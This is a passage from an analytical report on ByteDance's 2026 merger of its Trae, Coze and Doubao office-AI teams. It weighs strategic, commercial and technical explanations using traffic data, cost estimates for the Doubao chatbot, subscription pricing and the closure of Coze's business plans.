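- ByteDance didn't say how many new customers there were. If 1,000 companies joined 50,000 existing ones and 900 of the newcomers bought AI, the buyers would make up less than 2% of all customers. (These numbers are invented.)
- It didn't say how it sold the AI products. If Feishu included them in its standard package or discounted them heavily, nine in ten would be unsurprising.
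- Buying isn't using. A company can pay for an AI assistant for 500 employees and find that 30 of them open it in a normal week.

Existing customers would be better evidence on most of these points, because they already have working software and would have to decide separately to pay more for AI.

At the September conference, Feishu also said that its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its active subscriptions, had grown at 2.5 times the previous year's rate in the first half of 2026. If growth was 20% a year earlier, for example, it was now 50%, but Feishu gave neither number. This was its fastest growth since it was founded. Wallstreetcn also reported that the number of small and medium-sized customers had risen 70% in a year. These figures make it quite likely that Feishu was doing well, and it was already selling AI to nearly all its new customers as a separate business, so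 the reason for splitting it up is not obvious. ByteDance would presumably answer that the market was growing quickly and that a combined business could take more of it. The published figures can't show whether it could, because they all come from before the merger or very shortly after it.

A customer at the same conference, Walmart China head Zhu Xiaojing, said that AI had made individual employees more efficient but that these gains had not added up to a more efficient company. She thought this was because companies had not redesigned how work passes from one person to the next. If she is right, high AI sales to new customers could be followed by disappointing renewals, whichever department makes the software.

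### From internal competition to consolidation

Outside analysts have gone further than Liang and described the merger as the end of an internal race. In Shi Can's account, which is the clearest, ByteDance lets several teams try when nobody knows which product will succeed, and accepts some duplicated work in order to find out. Once the direction is clear, the duplicated work no longer provides any information, so the company stops it and moves the people to the product it has chosen.

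A rough calculation shows why running several teams at once can make sense. If each of four teams has an independent 30% chance of finding a product that people want, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 76%. For a large new market, the extra chance may well be worth the cost of three more teams. But the fourth team adds only about ten percentage points, and once a product has clearly succeeded, the others no longer help with the search. ByteDance's teams were also less independent than this calculation assumes, because several used the same models, and Trae Work and Coze's assistant came from the same department.

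According to Shi, ByteDance was approaching the market for work products at the start of 2026 with a general assistant (Doubao), office software (Feishu), a coding tool (Trae) and an agent-building tool (Coze). By the summer, these products were becoming similar and ByteDance was combining them. Shi sees the survival of the Trae editor and command-line tool as a sign that the company keeps what has proved useful even when it dissolves the organization around it.

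ByteDance has reorganized this way before. In November 2021, soon after Liang became chief executive, it moved Toutiao, its news app and once its most important product, into Douyin, along with Xigua Video and its search business. Toutiao lost its separate place because short video had become the main way ByteDance attracted users. In November 2023, the company sharply cut back its games business. It tried to sell successful games, closed most of those still in development, and kept a few experimental projects.

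These precedents support the backbone principle better than the story of a race between products. Toutiao and Douyin weren't two attempts at the same product, although Xigua Video and Douyin came closer to that. The games decision was mainly a retreat from a business that returned too little on ByteDance's investment. In all these cases, a product's past importance didn't protect its organization. Feishu, which had gained its high rank in the same 2021 reorganization, is another example.

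ByteDance seems to have become confident about the market for office AI and then chosen its largest AI product to lead in it, rather than picking the winner of an internal race. Doubao had won the competition for consumers by a huge margin, but its office features were still fairly light in the spring of 2026, and Doubao Work didn't exist when ByteDance decided to move the other teams. Trae Work was eleven weeks old, which isn't long enough to learn whether companies will keep paying for an office product or whether people will keep using it after the novelty wears off. Choosing Doubao could still be a good decision, but it relies more on Doubao's users and Liang's judgment than on experimental results. In reports of his remarks, Liang talks about concentrating resources and doesn't say that any race is over.

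Shi raises two objections to this way of running a company. The faster ByteDance concentrates its people on one choice, the more it wastes if the choice is wrong. With four teams, a bad product wastes roughly one team's work, and another team may already have something better. After a merger, a bad decision by Zhao Qi about the design of an office agent affects everyone, and ByteDance has no other product of its own to compare it with. It could still discover the mistake by losing customers to competitors. The company can reverse a decision, but some of the people and projects will be gone by then. In March 2024, for example, four months after the cuts to its games business, ByteDance returned the business to "incubation" under new leadership and kept part of its development work.

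Shi's other objection is that repeated moves make teams less sure of their future. A developer who has just seen Feishu lose its independence has less reason to spend three years on a difficult product, which is about how long Feishu took to build. Liang may have been aware of this. In September he attended Feishu's annual conference for the first time and recalled that Feishu had taken him longer to release than any other product. Wallstreetcn read this as a reply to fears that ByteDance was sidelining Feishu. The later departure of Trae's head is consistent with Shi's objection, but it may have had other causes, and one departure can't show that the merger unsettled the teams in general.

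### Changes in the model and chat teams

Changes in Seed, the division that develops ByteDance's AI models, are some evidence that the company was shifting its focus toward work products beyond the teams it merged. TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) reported on August 20 that the foundation-model team had created four new departments. Two of them handle post-training, in which developers take a model already trained on a large body of data and train it further for particular uses. Product Posttrain-Work covers business applications and agents for products including Doubao and Dola, and Product Posttrain-Chat covers consumer chat.

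This fits Liang's September argument well. Developers of a work agent now had a counterpart in Seed responsible for improving the model at that kind of task, and ByteDance had made the change before the Trae and Coze news came out. The change isn't evidence that work had become more important than chat, because the two departments had the same rank and TechNode gave no headcounts.

A clearer sign came a month later, when TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly cuts Doubao’s general-session team after app passes 200 million DAU* (2026), citing LatePost, reported that ByteDance was cutting about half of a Doubao team of roughly 50 people who handled strategy and evaluation for the chat product. Some would move to Feishu or Doubao's monetization team, and others might lose their jobs. ByteDance was also shrinking Product Posttrain-Chat because there was less dialogue work. TechNode mentioned no similar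 cut to the Work department.

Based on the two reports, it is fairly likely that ByteDance really was shifting toward work products. But the numbers are small, and ByteDance was still improving Doubao's chat, which had just passed 200 million daily users. A mature chat product may simply need fewer people to plan its development. The transfers to Feishu fit Liang's explanation, but a more commercial explanation fits the transfers to the monetization team at least as well.

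## The commercial explanation: Tencent's lead and the cost of free users

Most outside commentary attributes the reorganization to competition and money rather than to Liang's backbone principle. One argument is that Tencent was winning the market for office agents, and ByteDance had to stop dividing its effort among several products. The other is that Doubao's free users cost far more than they brought in, so ByteDance needed products people would pay for. The two arguments are independent, since Doubao would have lost money on free chat even if Tencent had never built an office agent.

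### The June traffic figures

On July 20, 2026, the Chinese research firm Analysys published a ranking of 17 office agents for desktop computers. Bianews' *腾讯WorkBuddy单月访问量破2000万，领先中国PC端AI原生办公智能体* (2026), a news report from the same day, puts total visits in June at more than 60 million and gives figures for the top three.

| Product | Company | Visits in June 2026 | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|---|
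| WorkBuddy | Tencent | 20.97 million | 35% |
| Trae IDE (Chinese version) | ByteDance | 12.79 million | 21% |
| QoderWork | Alibaba | 7.88 million | 13% |
| The other 14 products | Various | about 19 million | 31% |

Sinolytics' *China's desktop AI* lists about 32.6 million visits for Tencent's products, 14.4 million for ByteDance's and 9.2 million for Alibaba's, together around 93% of the traffic. The shares are based on a total of about 60.4 million visits, calculated from these figures.

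Wallstreetcn's *WorkBuddy PC端6月访问量突破2000万* repeats a widely quoted claim that WorkBuddy had more visits than the next two products combined. The claim is correct, but by only 300,000 visits, as Trae and QoderWork had 20.67 million between them. The company totals are better evidence of Tencent's lead, since Tencent had 54% of all visits, compared with 24% for ByteDance and 15% for Alibaba.

ByteDance was further behind in office work than its second place suggests, because the Trae product in the ranking is the code editor. Without the editor, ByteDance had about 1.6 million visits, including Coze's, or roughly a thirteenth of WorkBuddy's. This comparison is a bit unfair to ByteDance, because Trae Work only came out on June 9 and Analysys may have counted some of its visits with the editor's.

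Visits are also a poor guide to how many people use a product. June had about 21 working days in China, so WorkBuddy's whole figure could come from a million people who opened it once every working day, or from ten million who tried it twice and lost interest. Programmers may leave an editor open all day, so eight hours of work in Trae could count as one visit. Visits are an even poorer guide to revenue, because many visitors pay nothing and Tencent was advertising WorkBuddy heavily that month.

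Trae's second place could support either merging it or leaving it alone. The case for merging is that Doubao needed users who already trusted an agent with real work, which Trae had, and that Trae's office app was competing with Doubao for the same customers. In early August, Wallstreetcn found an advertisement for Trae Work in the elevator of a Beijing apartment building where WorkBuddy had been advertised shortly before. The ad offered new users 4,500 free credits. ByteDance was thus paying to promote one office agent while Feishu's and Doubao's teams were building another.

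The case for keeping Trae separate is that it was the only ByteDance product that came close to WorkBuddy, and programmers had chosen it under its own name. Trae Work also let users choose among models from several developers, as WorkBuddy did, while Doubao's office tools relied on ByteDance's own models. A merger could take away that choice, and with it some users' reason for using Trae Work.

ByteDance's August 24 plan partly achieved both by keeping the editor as a separate product and combining Trae Work with Doubao.

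### How far ByteDance was reacting to Tencent

WorkBuddy's traffic more than doubled in the three months after its desktop version came out in March, when it had between 8 and 9 million visits. Baobian (2026), in *腾讯、字节、阿里，抢着给打工人配“AI助理”*, attributes this growth to a simple design and a big push from Tencent. The main screen had a single chat box, and the developers replaced programmers' terms with plainer names such as "experts" and "skills". From June, Tencent also began connecting WorkBuddy to its other business products. Baobian concludes that ByteDance's and Alibaba's sudden reorganizations were "to some extent" a response.

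That is plausible, and the qualification is sensible. The Analysys ranking can't have been the trigger, because it came out only ten days before ByteDance split Feishu, and by then Feishu's and Doubao's teams were already testing a joint product. ByteDance's managers could have seen WorkBuddy's growth earlier, from their own data or from its advertisements. But ByteDance seems to have begun turning toward business customers before Tencent's lead was clear. In *字节豆包日收入不足百万，Seedance毛利率达70%* (LatePost, 2026), Gao Honghao and Chen Jiahui report that a senior ByteDance executive visited Anthropic around April. Soon afterwards the company started moving AI resources from mass-market products like Doubao to products for businesses. WorkBuddy's desktop version was about a month old at the time.

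Tencent's example is also some evidence against the structure ByteDance chose. According to DoNews, WorkBuddy grew out of CodeBuddy, a programming tool that more than 90% of Tencent's engineers used. Its team found that a screen full of code put off people who don't program, so it built a version for them. Over 2,000 of Tencent's non-technical employees were using that version every day before the public test. Trae Work came out of Trae in much the same way. Tencent's leaders had long believed that AI would spread through many applications and that not everything should go through a chatbot. WorkBuddy succeeded outside Yuanbao, Tencent's chatbot, which had never really taken off.

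A company that only wanted to copy the leader would therefore have kept Trae Work separate and spent more on it. Tencent's lead explains ByteDance's hurry fairly well, but not why ByteDance put Doubao in charge.

Merging products also doesn't add traffic by itself. Even combined, ByteDance's ranked products had 14.4 million visits, well below WorkBuddy's total. The merger could help only if the combined team built something better, or if Doubao's very large audience started using it.

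### Why free users cost money

Doubao has to generate a new answer for every request, whereas a news app can store an article once and send copies to millions of readers at almost no extra cost. The model writes each answer a word or so at a time and refers back to the conversation so far at every step, so long exchanges keep expensive chips busy for longer. ByteDance can process many requests together and has made its models cheaper to run, but each new answer still costs something.

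Doubao's costs rise roughly in proportion to peak use, because twice as many users at the busiest hour need roughly twice as many chips. Mogen Shangyansuo's *2亿人用不活一个豆包* (2026), a commentary on Doubao's finances, goes further and exaggerates in saying that costs can jump exponentially when many people use the service at once. Even roughly proportional costs are a problem for a free product, which can't count on its cost per user falling as it grows, as older internet companies could.

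LatePost reported in June that the Doubao app had more than 200 million daily users and took in less than 1 million yuan (about $150,000) a day, mostly commissions on shopping. The *Hong Kong Economic Journal*, summarizing the article, adds that people bought about 10 million yuan of goods a day through the app. By May, Doubao's computing cost tens of millions of yuan a day.

Revenue was therefore at most half a fen (0.005 yuan) per daily user. Gao and Chen estimate that 15 to 20 minutes of text chat, a typical day's use, costs a few fen. Even text chat lost money, and reasoning, image recognition, voice calls and video calls cost several times to dozens of times as much. These costs don't include the data centers for training the models.

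LatePost estimated the cost from the prices Volcano Engine charges outside customers, adjusting for its profit margin and for how people use Doubao. In the same article, LatePost also reported that the Seedance video model brings in over 1 billion yuan a month, about enough to offset Doubao's computing costs. That implies a cost of around 35 million yuan a day, which serves as a rough check on the estimate. But a week later Volcano Engine's head, Tan Dai, said every Seedance revenue figure in circulation was wrong and too high, which makes the check less reliable.

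Long's *豆包正式推出收费版，三档定价、最高一年6000元，贵不贵？* cites a much higher estimate from the brokerage Guolian Minsheng, which put the cost of a day's free service at 132 million to 240 million yuan. Some of the difference may come from confusing the Doubao app with the Doubao models. ByteDance's widely quoted figure of 180 trillion tokens a day (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) covers the models, which paying companies also use through Volcano Engine. Attributing all of those tokens to the free app would greatly overstate its cost. LatePost's lower range is the better estimate, and even at the bottom of that range, Doubao cost at least ten times what it earned.

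ByteDance could most likely have carried the cost of Doubao for years if it expected something in return, so it is too strong to say that the cost forced the merger. At 35 million yuan a day, Doubao would cost about 13 billion yuan a year. LatePost reports that ByteDance's planned capital spending for 2026, just over 200 billion yuan, was equal to about 60% of its 2025 profit, which implies a profit of some 330 billion yuan. Doubao's cost would be about 4% of that. Huxiu reports that ByteDance's net profit fell by more than 70% in 2025, so the two articles presumably use different measures of profit.

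### February's campaigns and June's subscriptions

China's internet companies had spent heavily to attract these users. Around the Lunar New Year holiday in February 2026, Tencent gave away 1 billion yuan in cash through Yuanbao, Alibaba spent 3 billion yuan on free food, shopping and entertainment for Qwen users, and Doubao was the exclusive AI partner of the state broadcaster's holiday gala. Daily users reached 145 million for Doubao, 73.5 million for Qwen and 40.5 million for Yuanbao. Yicai Global writes that traffic fell almost as quickly as it had risen, and that the companies kept far fewer of the new users than they had hoped.

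Doubao's later numbers don't fit that description, though it may describe Yuanbao well. Doubao's monthly users rose from 345 million in March to 382 million in June. Daily users also passed the February peak, though reports disagree on whether they reached 200 million by June or only in September. ByteDance's difficulty was more that its users stayed and it had to pay for their computing every day.

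On June 24, ByteDance began selling subscriptions to a professional version of Doubao and kept the free version:

- The standard plan cost 68 yuan a month, or 688 yuan a year. It gave subscribers at least five times the free allowance for office tasks and the "expert" mode.
- The middle plan cost 200 yuan a month, or 2,048 yuan a year, for four times the standard allowance.
- The top plan cost 500 yuan a month, or 5,088 yuan a year, for ten times the standard allowance.

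The two larger plans both cost 50 yuan per standard allowance, so heavy users got a discount of about a quarter. In effect, subscribers were buying computing for work. The main new feature was an office mode in which an agent could operate the user's computer and browser, run scheduled tasks and edit documents. By charging for this, ByteDance could keep everyday chat free and still get revenue from the users who cost the most to serve.

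The plans were unlikely to cover the full cost of computing. At 68 yuan a month, ByteDance would need nearly 16 million subscribers, about 4% of Doubao's monthly users, to pay for 35 million yuan of computing a day, and more to cover the extra computing those subscribers use. Morgan Stanley, in projections Long cites, assumes that between 0.3% and 3% of users subscribe. Its most optimistic case is revenue of $1.5 billion a year, or about 10 billion yuan, which is less than the annual computing cost of about 13 billion yuan. Its middle case is $426 million to $684 million.

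The price may also have been too high for many users. According to Huxiu, Chinese users are willing to pay an average of 48.3 yuan a month for AI. Huxiu also says that students and older people, who make up much of Doubao's audience, have little use for an office agent, while professionals who need one thought Doubao wasn't good enough.

The best commercial argument for moving Trae and Coze into Doubao is that Doubao had started charging for work features before they were especially good, and the Trae and Coze teams had the abilities it lacked. If those teams could make the office mode worth 68 yuan, Doubao would have a large business even if only a small fraction of its 382 million users paid for it.

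But moving the teams did not make free chat cheaper to provide. The merger could reduce duplicated development and might bring in more subscribers, but both would take time. Other companies addressed the same problem more directly. According to Long, the Chinese AI companies MiniMax, Zhipu and Kimi and Alibaba's cloud business all tightened free use or changed how they charged in 2026, and Zhipu raised its prices to developers three times, by more than 60% in total. Reports from June also suggest that ByteDance wasn't in a great hurry for subscription revenue. The share of users who paid was not one of its main targets for Doubao in 2026, and its first aim was to find out whether people valued the professional version.

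LatePost's account of the Anthropic visit also supports the commercial explanation. Anthropic had only about 30 million daily users, but its coding tool Claude Code, launched in May 2025, reached $1 billion in annualized revenue within six months and $2.5 billion by February 2026. After the visit, ByteDance gave more weight to Volcano Engine's model business and set it a target of ten times the revenue. Over the year, it also roughly doubled a data-review team to more than 3,000 people to clean training data for coding models. If the unnamed sources are right, ByteDance wanted AI products that businesses would pay for. But Claude Code's success would have been at least as good a reason to build up Trae as a separate business.

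### The same summer at Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu

ByteDance's rivals were reorganizing too. In late July, at almost the same time as ByteDance split Feishu, Alibaba combined three office agents, QoderWork, Wukong and MuleRun, into one product, Qwen Office. Baobian attributes Alibaba's late start to internal competition. QoderWork's desktop version had come out at nearly the same time as WorkBuddy's, but Alibaba was also backing Wukong and MuleRun. Tencent moved QClaw, an agent that operates a computer remotely, into the organization that runs WorkBuddy. Baidu is a weaker example because it mainly launched a new office agent, DuMate, rather than merging old ones.

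DoNews attributes the pattern mostly to imitation. It says WorkBuddy's success showed the other companies that desktop office agents were valuable, so they stopped spreading their efforts and concentrated there. The timing is consistent with this, since Tencent launched WorkBuddy in March, and ByteDance and Alibaba consolidated in July and August. ByteDance and Alibaba acted within days of each other in July, so neither is likely to have copied the other, but both could have been following Tencent.

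Similar moves abroad suggest a common cause. *中信建投：从Chat走向Work，AI Coding后的下一潜力市场*, an analysis by Yang Aili and colleagues at the brokerage CSC Financial, notes that Anthropic launched an office agent, Claude Cowork, at the start of the year and that OpenAI combined its coding agent, Codex, with ChatGPT over the summer. Neither company had any reason to worry about WorkBuddy, but both had seen coding agents earn real money and could expect the same technology to work for a much larger group of people. Yang and colleagues count about 50 million programmers and a billion office workers worldwide.

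The Chinese companies also shared a cost problem, and Tencent's accounts are better evidence of it than any estimate for Doubao. In the first quarter of 2026, Tencent's adjusted operating profit was 75.6 billion yuan. Excluding five new AI products, among them Yuanbao and WorkBuddy, it would have been 84.4 billion. The difference is 8.8 billion yuan, or nearly 100 million a day, although this includes marketing and development as well as computing for users. eWeek reports a substantial loss in Alibaba's AI applications business over the same period.

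A common cause probably explains why all these companies turned to office work in 2026, and Tencent's early success explains why ByteDance and Alibaba moved so quickly in the summer. Neither required the companies to organize that work in a particular way. Tencent built around a dedicated agent, Alibaba merged three agents under the name of its chatbot, and ByteDance moved its agent teams into its chatbot's group. If ByteDance copied anyone's design, it was more likely OpenAI's than Tencent's, because OpenAI also had the most popular chatbot in its market and joined a coding agent to it.

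Tencent's lead was also less secure than it looked in June. By October, Alibaba's Qwen Office was first among office agents, with 46.7 million monthly users, ahead of Tencent's WorkBuddy and the new Doubao Work, according to QuestMobile data in Ye Xiaodan (2026), *QuestMobile：AI办公应用规模三个月增长84.4%*. This doesn't show that Alibaba overtook Tencent on the June measure, which came from Analysys, because QuestMobile must be counting many more products or devices. QuestMobile's October total of 193 million users, up 84.4% since July, implies about 105 million users in July, but Analysys counted only about 60 million visits in June, and the same products can't have more users than visits. QuestMobile's figure for Qwen Office, for example, combines several kinds of device.

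### Whether Chinese companies will pay

The commercial case depends on office customers paying more than chatbot users did, and there was a well-known reason to doubt they would. Zhang Fa'en, chief scientist at the Chinese enterprise AI company AInnovation, told Yicai that Chinese companies have not fully developed the habit of paying for software by subscription. In the United States, he said, that market is mature, and an agent essentially takes over from the person who operates the software. A Chinese firm that has always used free or cheap software has to accept the idea of a monthly bill before it can judge an agent by the hours it saves, as an American firm already paying for dozens of programs can.

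Zhang added that companies buy software to cut costs, not to experiment, so an agent has to fit into a particular business process. Bamboo Works' *AI agents reshaping office ecosystem* lists further reasons for companies' hesitation in August 2026. Agents were still unreliable at complicated tasks involving several programs, companies kept their data in separate systems, computing charges were hard to control, and managers worried about leaks. A finance director can budget much more easily for a fixed fee per employee than for an agent whose bill depends on how long each task takes.

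If these doubts proved right, ByteDance's turn to office work could increase its losses. Free or heavily discounted office users cost more in computing than the chatbot users ByteDance was already struggling to pay for.

Later evidence is more encouraging. Kingsoft Office, which makes the WPS office software, said its profit rose by between 210% and 264% in the first half of 2026 and cited demand for AI office products as one reason, though a rise that large probably had other causes too. Tencent's figures are more direct evidence. Yicai's *Tencent, ByteDance Tout AI Office App Gains as User Numbers Surge* reports that WorkBuddy's annualized revenue had passed $500 million by November, twice that of Tencent's seven-year-old video-meeting service. Caixin's *腾讯WorkBuddy和豆包办公日活破千万和800万 办公智能体竞争加剧* (2026) rates Doubao Work as even better at making money, although it has fewer users.

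Tencent calculated its figure by annualizing a single week's sales, so one good promotion could inflate it. The figure works out to about $50 a year, or 28 yuan a month, for each of WorkBuddy's 10 million daily users. That is less than the 48.3 yuan Huxiu gives as the average user's limit, but the 28 yuan average includes people who pay nothing. By August, Tencent had told investors that WorkBuddy's paying users were fairly profitable, according to Yang and colleagues.

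These results are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the doubt, that hardly anyone in China will pay for office AI. They are less informative about companies, because Tencent's total doesn't separate purchases by companies from purchases by individual employees. Yicai's *China's Office Agents Rivalry Shifts From Desktop to Enterprise Market* described the competition in September as moving toward business customers, who can pay more but are harder to win.

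## The technical explanation, tested on Coze

A third explanation of the merger is that AI models became good enough at planning that people no longer needed a separate tool for laying out an agent's steps, so ByteDance had little reason to keep selling one. Coze is a good test of this explanation because it began as such a tool. On October 29, 2026, two months after moving the team, ByteDance announced that it would end Coze's business plans.

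### The argument

DoNews makes the case at length. An unnamed employee who works on office AI at a large Chinese technology company made much the same case in Jiemian's *Coze企业版将下线，独立开发工具生存空间被AI办公挤占* (2026). The argument runs as follows:

1. Low-code workflows made up for models that could not plan. In 2023 a person still had to supply the order of the steps.
2. Models can now plan and use tools. The employee told Jiemian that long context (taking in a lot of material at once), planning, tool use and multi-step work had become basic abilities.
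3. A separate platform for laying out steps therefore loses its purpose. DoNews calls the canvas a "temporary product" of the period when models were too weak.

The second premise is the easiest to accept, because by autumn 2026 millions of people were describing tasks to office agents in a sentence or two and letting the agents find the files and tools.

The first premise is only partly right, which weakens the conclusion. In the battery briefing, separate steps also let ordinary code apply the exact rules and let the analyst trace errors, which would be useful even if the model planned well. People used Coze's canvas partly to do the planning for the model and partly to keep control of the process, and better models mainly remove the first reason.

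### Two revenue figures that disagree

DoNews illustrates the difference with a check on revenue data. Suppose a company's sales department reports second-quarter revenue of 52 million yuan, while the accounts show 49.4 million (both figures are invented for this report).

With a workflow, someone has to decide beforehand what should happen when the figures differ:

1. The workflow fetches both totals. If they are within 0.5% of each other, it reports a match and stops.
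2. If they aren't, it checks whether one department included tax and the other didn't.
3. If that doesn't explain the gap, it looks for orders that customers signed in late June but received in July, since sales may count an order when the customer signs and accounts may count it on delivery.
4. If there is still a gap, it sends the case to someone in finance.

If the cause is a 2.6 million yuan order signed on June 29 and delivered on July 3, step 3 finds it, and will find similar orders every quarter. If the cause is a refund that accounts deducted and sales overlooked, the workflow goes to step 4, and a person has to investigate each such case until someone adds a rule for refunds.

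An agent asked to "find out why these two figures differ" might notice that the gap is exactly 2.6 million yuan. It could then search both sets of records for a transaction of that size and find the refund, without anyone having to think of refunds in advance.

The agent can also make mistakes that are harder to correct. If a refund and a late order both happen to be worth 2.6 million yuan, the agent may find one, stop looking and write a convincing explanation. It might then take a different route next quarter. The workflow could make the same mistake, but it would always do so at step 3, where the finance department could fix it once.

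The agent is clearly the better choice for a one-off investigation, but there is still a good case for fixed steps in a check that auditors will ask about every quarter.

### What planning models don't replace

Fixed steps can also be much cheaper for frequent tasks. To sort 10,000 customer emails a month into three or four categories, a workflow might call a model once per email, while an agent that decides how to handle each email from scratch might call it five times or more.

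Another objection concerns existing Coze workflows, which DoNews notes are connected to customers' data, permissions and business rules. Suppose a retailer's order system sends every complaint to a Coze workflow and waits for an answer. The retailer can't replace this by telling its employees to ask an agent, because no employee is involved. A programmer has to connect the order system to something else, test it, and make sure the new tool can access only the records it should.

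The employee who spoke to Jiemian accepted much of this. The employee said open development platforms would still be valuable to large companies that have complicated processes or deeply linked systems, or that need to run the software on their own machines. Gao Ting, a research vice president at Gartner, told Jiemian that no fully mature single product yet gives agents all the company information they need, so companies have to assemble their own from separate parts. Even in the article that makes it, then, the technical argument applies mainly to ordinary employees with fairly ordinary tasks.

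Both the argument and the objections tend to leave out a middle course, in which a model that can write software writes the fixed steps. The finance manager could describe the revenue rules in plain language and get a program that applies them identically every quarter, without having to draw the steps. But without a canvas to inspect, she could check the steps only if she could read code or the product also showed her a diagram.

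Coze had already moved partly in this direction. According to China.com's *字节AI开发平台“扣子”企业版下架* (2026), in December 2025 the team turned Coze's development platform into "Coze Programming", a tool in which AI writes the application's code. When Jiemian's reporters tried Coze in November 2026, they found that the drag-and-drop canvas was no longer the main way to build applications and that Coze now hardly differed from Doubao Work.

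The best evidence for the technical explanation is that Coze's developers moved away from the canvas eight months before the merger, while they still worked in another department. The reorganization can't have caused that decision, and better models very likely did.

### The October 29 notice

ByteDance's notice set three dates, which applied to different customers:

| Date | Plans | What changes |
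|---|---|---|
| November 30, 2026 | Enterprise Standard and Enterprise Flagship | No sales to new customers |
| December 31, 2026 | Old Personal Advanced, Team and Enterprise plans bought through Volcano Engine | Service ends |
| December 31, 2027 | Current business plans | Service ends, at the latest |

Southern Metropolis Daily's *字节AI应用“扣子”将全面下线，团队此前已并入豆包* (2026) gives the fullest account of the terms. Customers on the current plans can still renew or add seats, but no subscription can run past the end of 2027. Companies that had signed a contract without completing their order had to ask their account manager what would happen.

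ByteDance will automatically refund any time left on the old plans after December 31, 2026, to the customer's Volcano Engine account. For example, a customer whose old Team plan runs to the end of March 2027 will lose three months of service and be refunded for them. Current plans should rarely need a refund because ByteDance has capped their end dates.

ByteDance did not explain in the notice how customers could export and back up the chats, agents' stored memories, files, programming projects and low-code workflows they had on Coze. It said it would do so in a later notice.

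Exporting a workflow is harder than exporting a document. A file listing the retailer's steps and instructions would help a programmer rebuild its complaints workflow. To handle complaints again, the retailer would also need somewhere to run the steps, access to the same customer records, and a new address where the order system could send complaints. Customers can't estimate how much work a move will take until ByteDance explains what the exported files will contain and which products can open them.

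On November 4, after several days of news coverage, the Coze team issued a clarification. National Business Daily's *字节旗下扣子* (2026) reported that evening that the team called the change a "pause" in new sales while it combined and upgraded its services for companies. The team also said it intended to offer new products and plans for business customers. Existing customers would keep their features and support for the length of their contracts, up to the date when ByteDance closed their plan.

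The clarification softened the wording more than the decision. ByteDance usually has to end a pause by resuming sales of the same product, but it still intended to close these plans. The promise of replacements matters because it means ByteDance was not giving up on Coze's business customers. But it gave them no prices, features or launch date, so a company deciding in November whether to wait had very little information.

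### Coze as a whole is not closing

Southern Metropolis Daily's headline announced that Coze would go "fully offline", although the article beneath it correctly described the business plans. China.com states outright that ByteDance is ending the business plans and not the whole product. The other versions of Coze stand as follows:

- **Personal plans.** The notice ended one old plan for individuals, Personal Advanced, and only for people who had bought it through Volcano Engine. ByteDance announced no closing date for Coze's current personal plans.
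- **The open-source version.** ByteDance released Coze Studio, the development platform, under the Apache 2.0 license, according to Yudao AI (2025), in *企业级 AI Agent 实战*. The license permits anyone to run, change and sell the software, and ByteDance can't withdraw it for code already published. ByteDance could stop updating Coze Studio, in which case users would have to fix bugs and security problems themselves.
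- **The overseas version.** The notice dealt with Chinese plans, and neither China.com nor Southern Metropolis Daily reports an end date for Coze abroad. Its position was therefore about as uncertain as it had been in August.

A company with its own engineers could probably move to Coze Studio and keep working on a canvas. It would have to pay for its own servers and model use, and its workflows might need rebuilding. This isn't much of an alternative for a small firm that chose Coze because it had no engineers.

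The technical explanation doesn't easily account for the survival of the personal plans. Planning models should make personal use of Coze redundant first, because an individual who wants a daily summary can switch to a general assistant in a minute. Companies have complicated processes and connected systems, so they should be the last to leave, but ByteDance announced the closures in the opposite order.

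Overlap with Doubao Work explains the order better. A person familiar with the matter told Jiemian that ByteDance now treated Doubao Work as its core AI product, and that Coze's business plans overlapped with it in customers and features. ByteDance may close the personal plans later, which would weaken this explanation.

### A market leader with small sales

Commentators often contrast Coze's closure with its leading 19.3% share of its market in 2025. That lead is weaker evidence against a technical cause than it seems, because a product can lead a market that is about to disappear. The research firm IDC first calculated shares of this market for 2025, so there is no earlier figure to show whether the market was growing.

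ifeng Tech's *一年卖了5000万，第一批明星AI产品还是下线了* (2026) cites IDC's estimate that the market for agent-building platforms on the public cloud, where the supplier runs the software and customers use it over the internet, was worth about 250 million yuan a year. Coze's share comes to roughly 48 million yuan, ahead of Baidu's cloud business with 13.9% of the market and Tencent's with 12.6%. LatePost's figures imply that computing for Doubao's free chatbot costs 35 million yuan a day, so a year of Coze's sales would have paid for less than a day and a half of it.

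ifeng Tech concludes that the leading product couldn't support itself. That may be true, but the evidence doesn't establish it. IDC left out payments for model use, and Coze's customers presumably bought a good deal of that from ByteDance as well. DoNews is more careful, noting that ByteDance has never published the business plans' revenue, renewal rate or costs.

IDC also measured a much larger market, which is harder to reconcile with the technical argument. In 2025, companies spent about 1.75 billion yuan on agent-building platforms that they ran on private systems, seven times as much as on the public cloud. ByteDance also led this market, where Volcano Engine's HiAgent had a 17.8% share. That works out to about 310 million yuan, more than six times Coze's sales.

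If better models had removed the need for such platforms altogether, HiAgent should be in trouble too, and nothing in the coverage suggests that ByteDance plans to close it. However, these figures are for 2025, and according to Liang, agents became usable only at the end of that year, so 2026 sales would be a much better test. The 2025 figures do show that Coze's business plans were a small part of ByteDance's business in agent-building tools.

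DoNews gives a plausible account of how Coze ended up there. People could use general assistants for simple tasks for free. Customers with demanding tasks tried out their ideas on Coze, then often built their own systems from open-source software to keep control of their data. ByteDance made this easier in July 2025 by publishing Coze's code. Customers were therefore using Coze at the stage when they were likely to spend least.

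The commentary *字节的AI战略收拢* (Tech商业, 2026) treats the closure as a strategic decision rather than a technical one, and describes similar pressure on Coze from inside ByteDance. Doubao Work was to serve office users and Volcano Engine companies that wanted their own systems, which left little room for a separate Coze subscription.

### The July price change

In July 2026, a month before the merger, ByteDance raised the price of the Enterprise Standard plan from 498 to 980 yuan a month and the number of included users from two to five. The price per user fell 21%, from 249 to 196 yuan, but the minimum bill almost doubled.

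Whether this was a discount depended on team size. A team of five paid less per person than a team of two had paid before, but a team of two now paid 490 yuan per person. Assuming each extra seat had previously cost 249 yuan, the new plan was cheaper only for teams of four or more.

Small differences like this can determine whether a workflow is worth having. Suppose a two-person team's workflow saves 20 hours of work a month, worth 60 yuan an hour, and takes four hours a month to check and maintain. The net saving is 960 yuan a month. Before paying for model use, the team would have come out 462 yuan ahead at the old price and lost 20 yuan at the new one.

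According to DoNews, ByteDance added project spaces and collaboration among several agents to the plan, and said the new features would raise its service and operating costs. The Coze team was evidently still trying to sell to larger groups of employees in July, which makes it unlikely that ByteDance had already decided the product was technically obsolete. Models did not change enough between July and October to explain the reversal. The organization did change a great deal in those months, when Coze got a new boss and Doubao Work launched.

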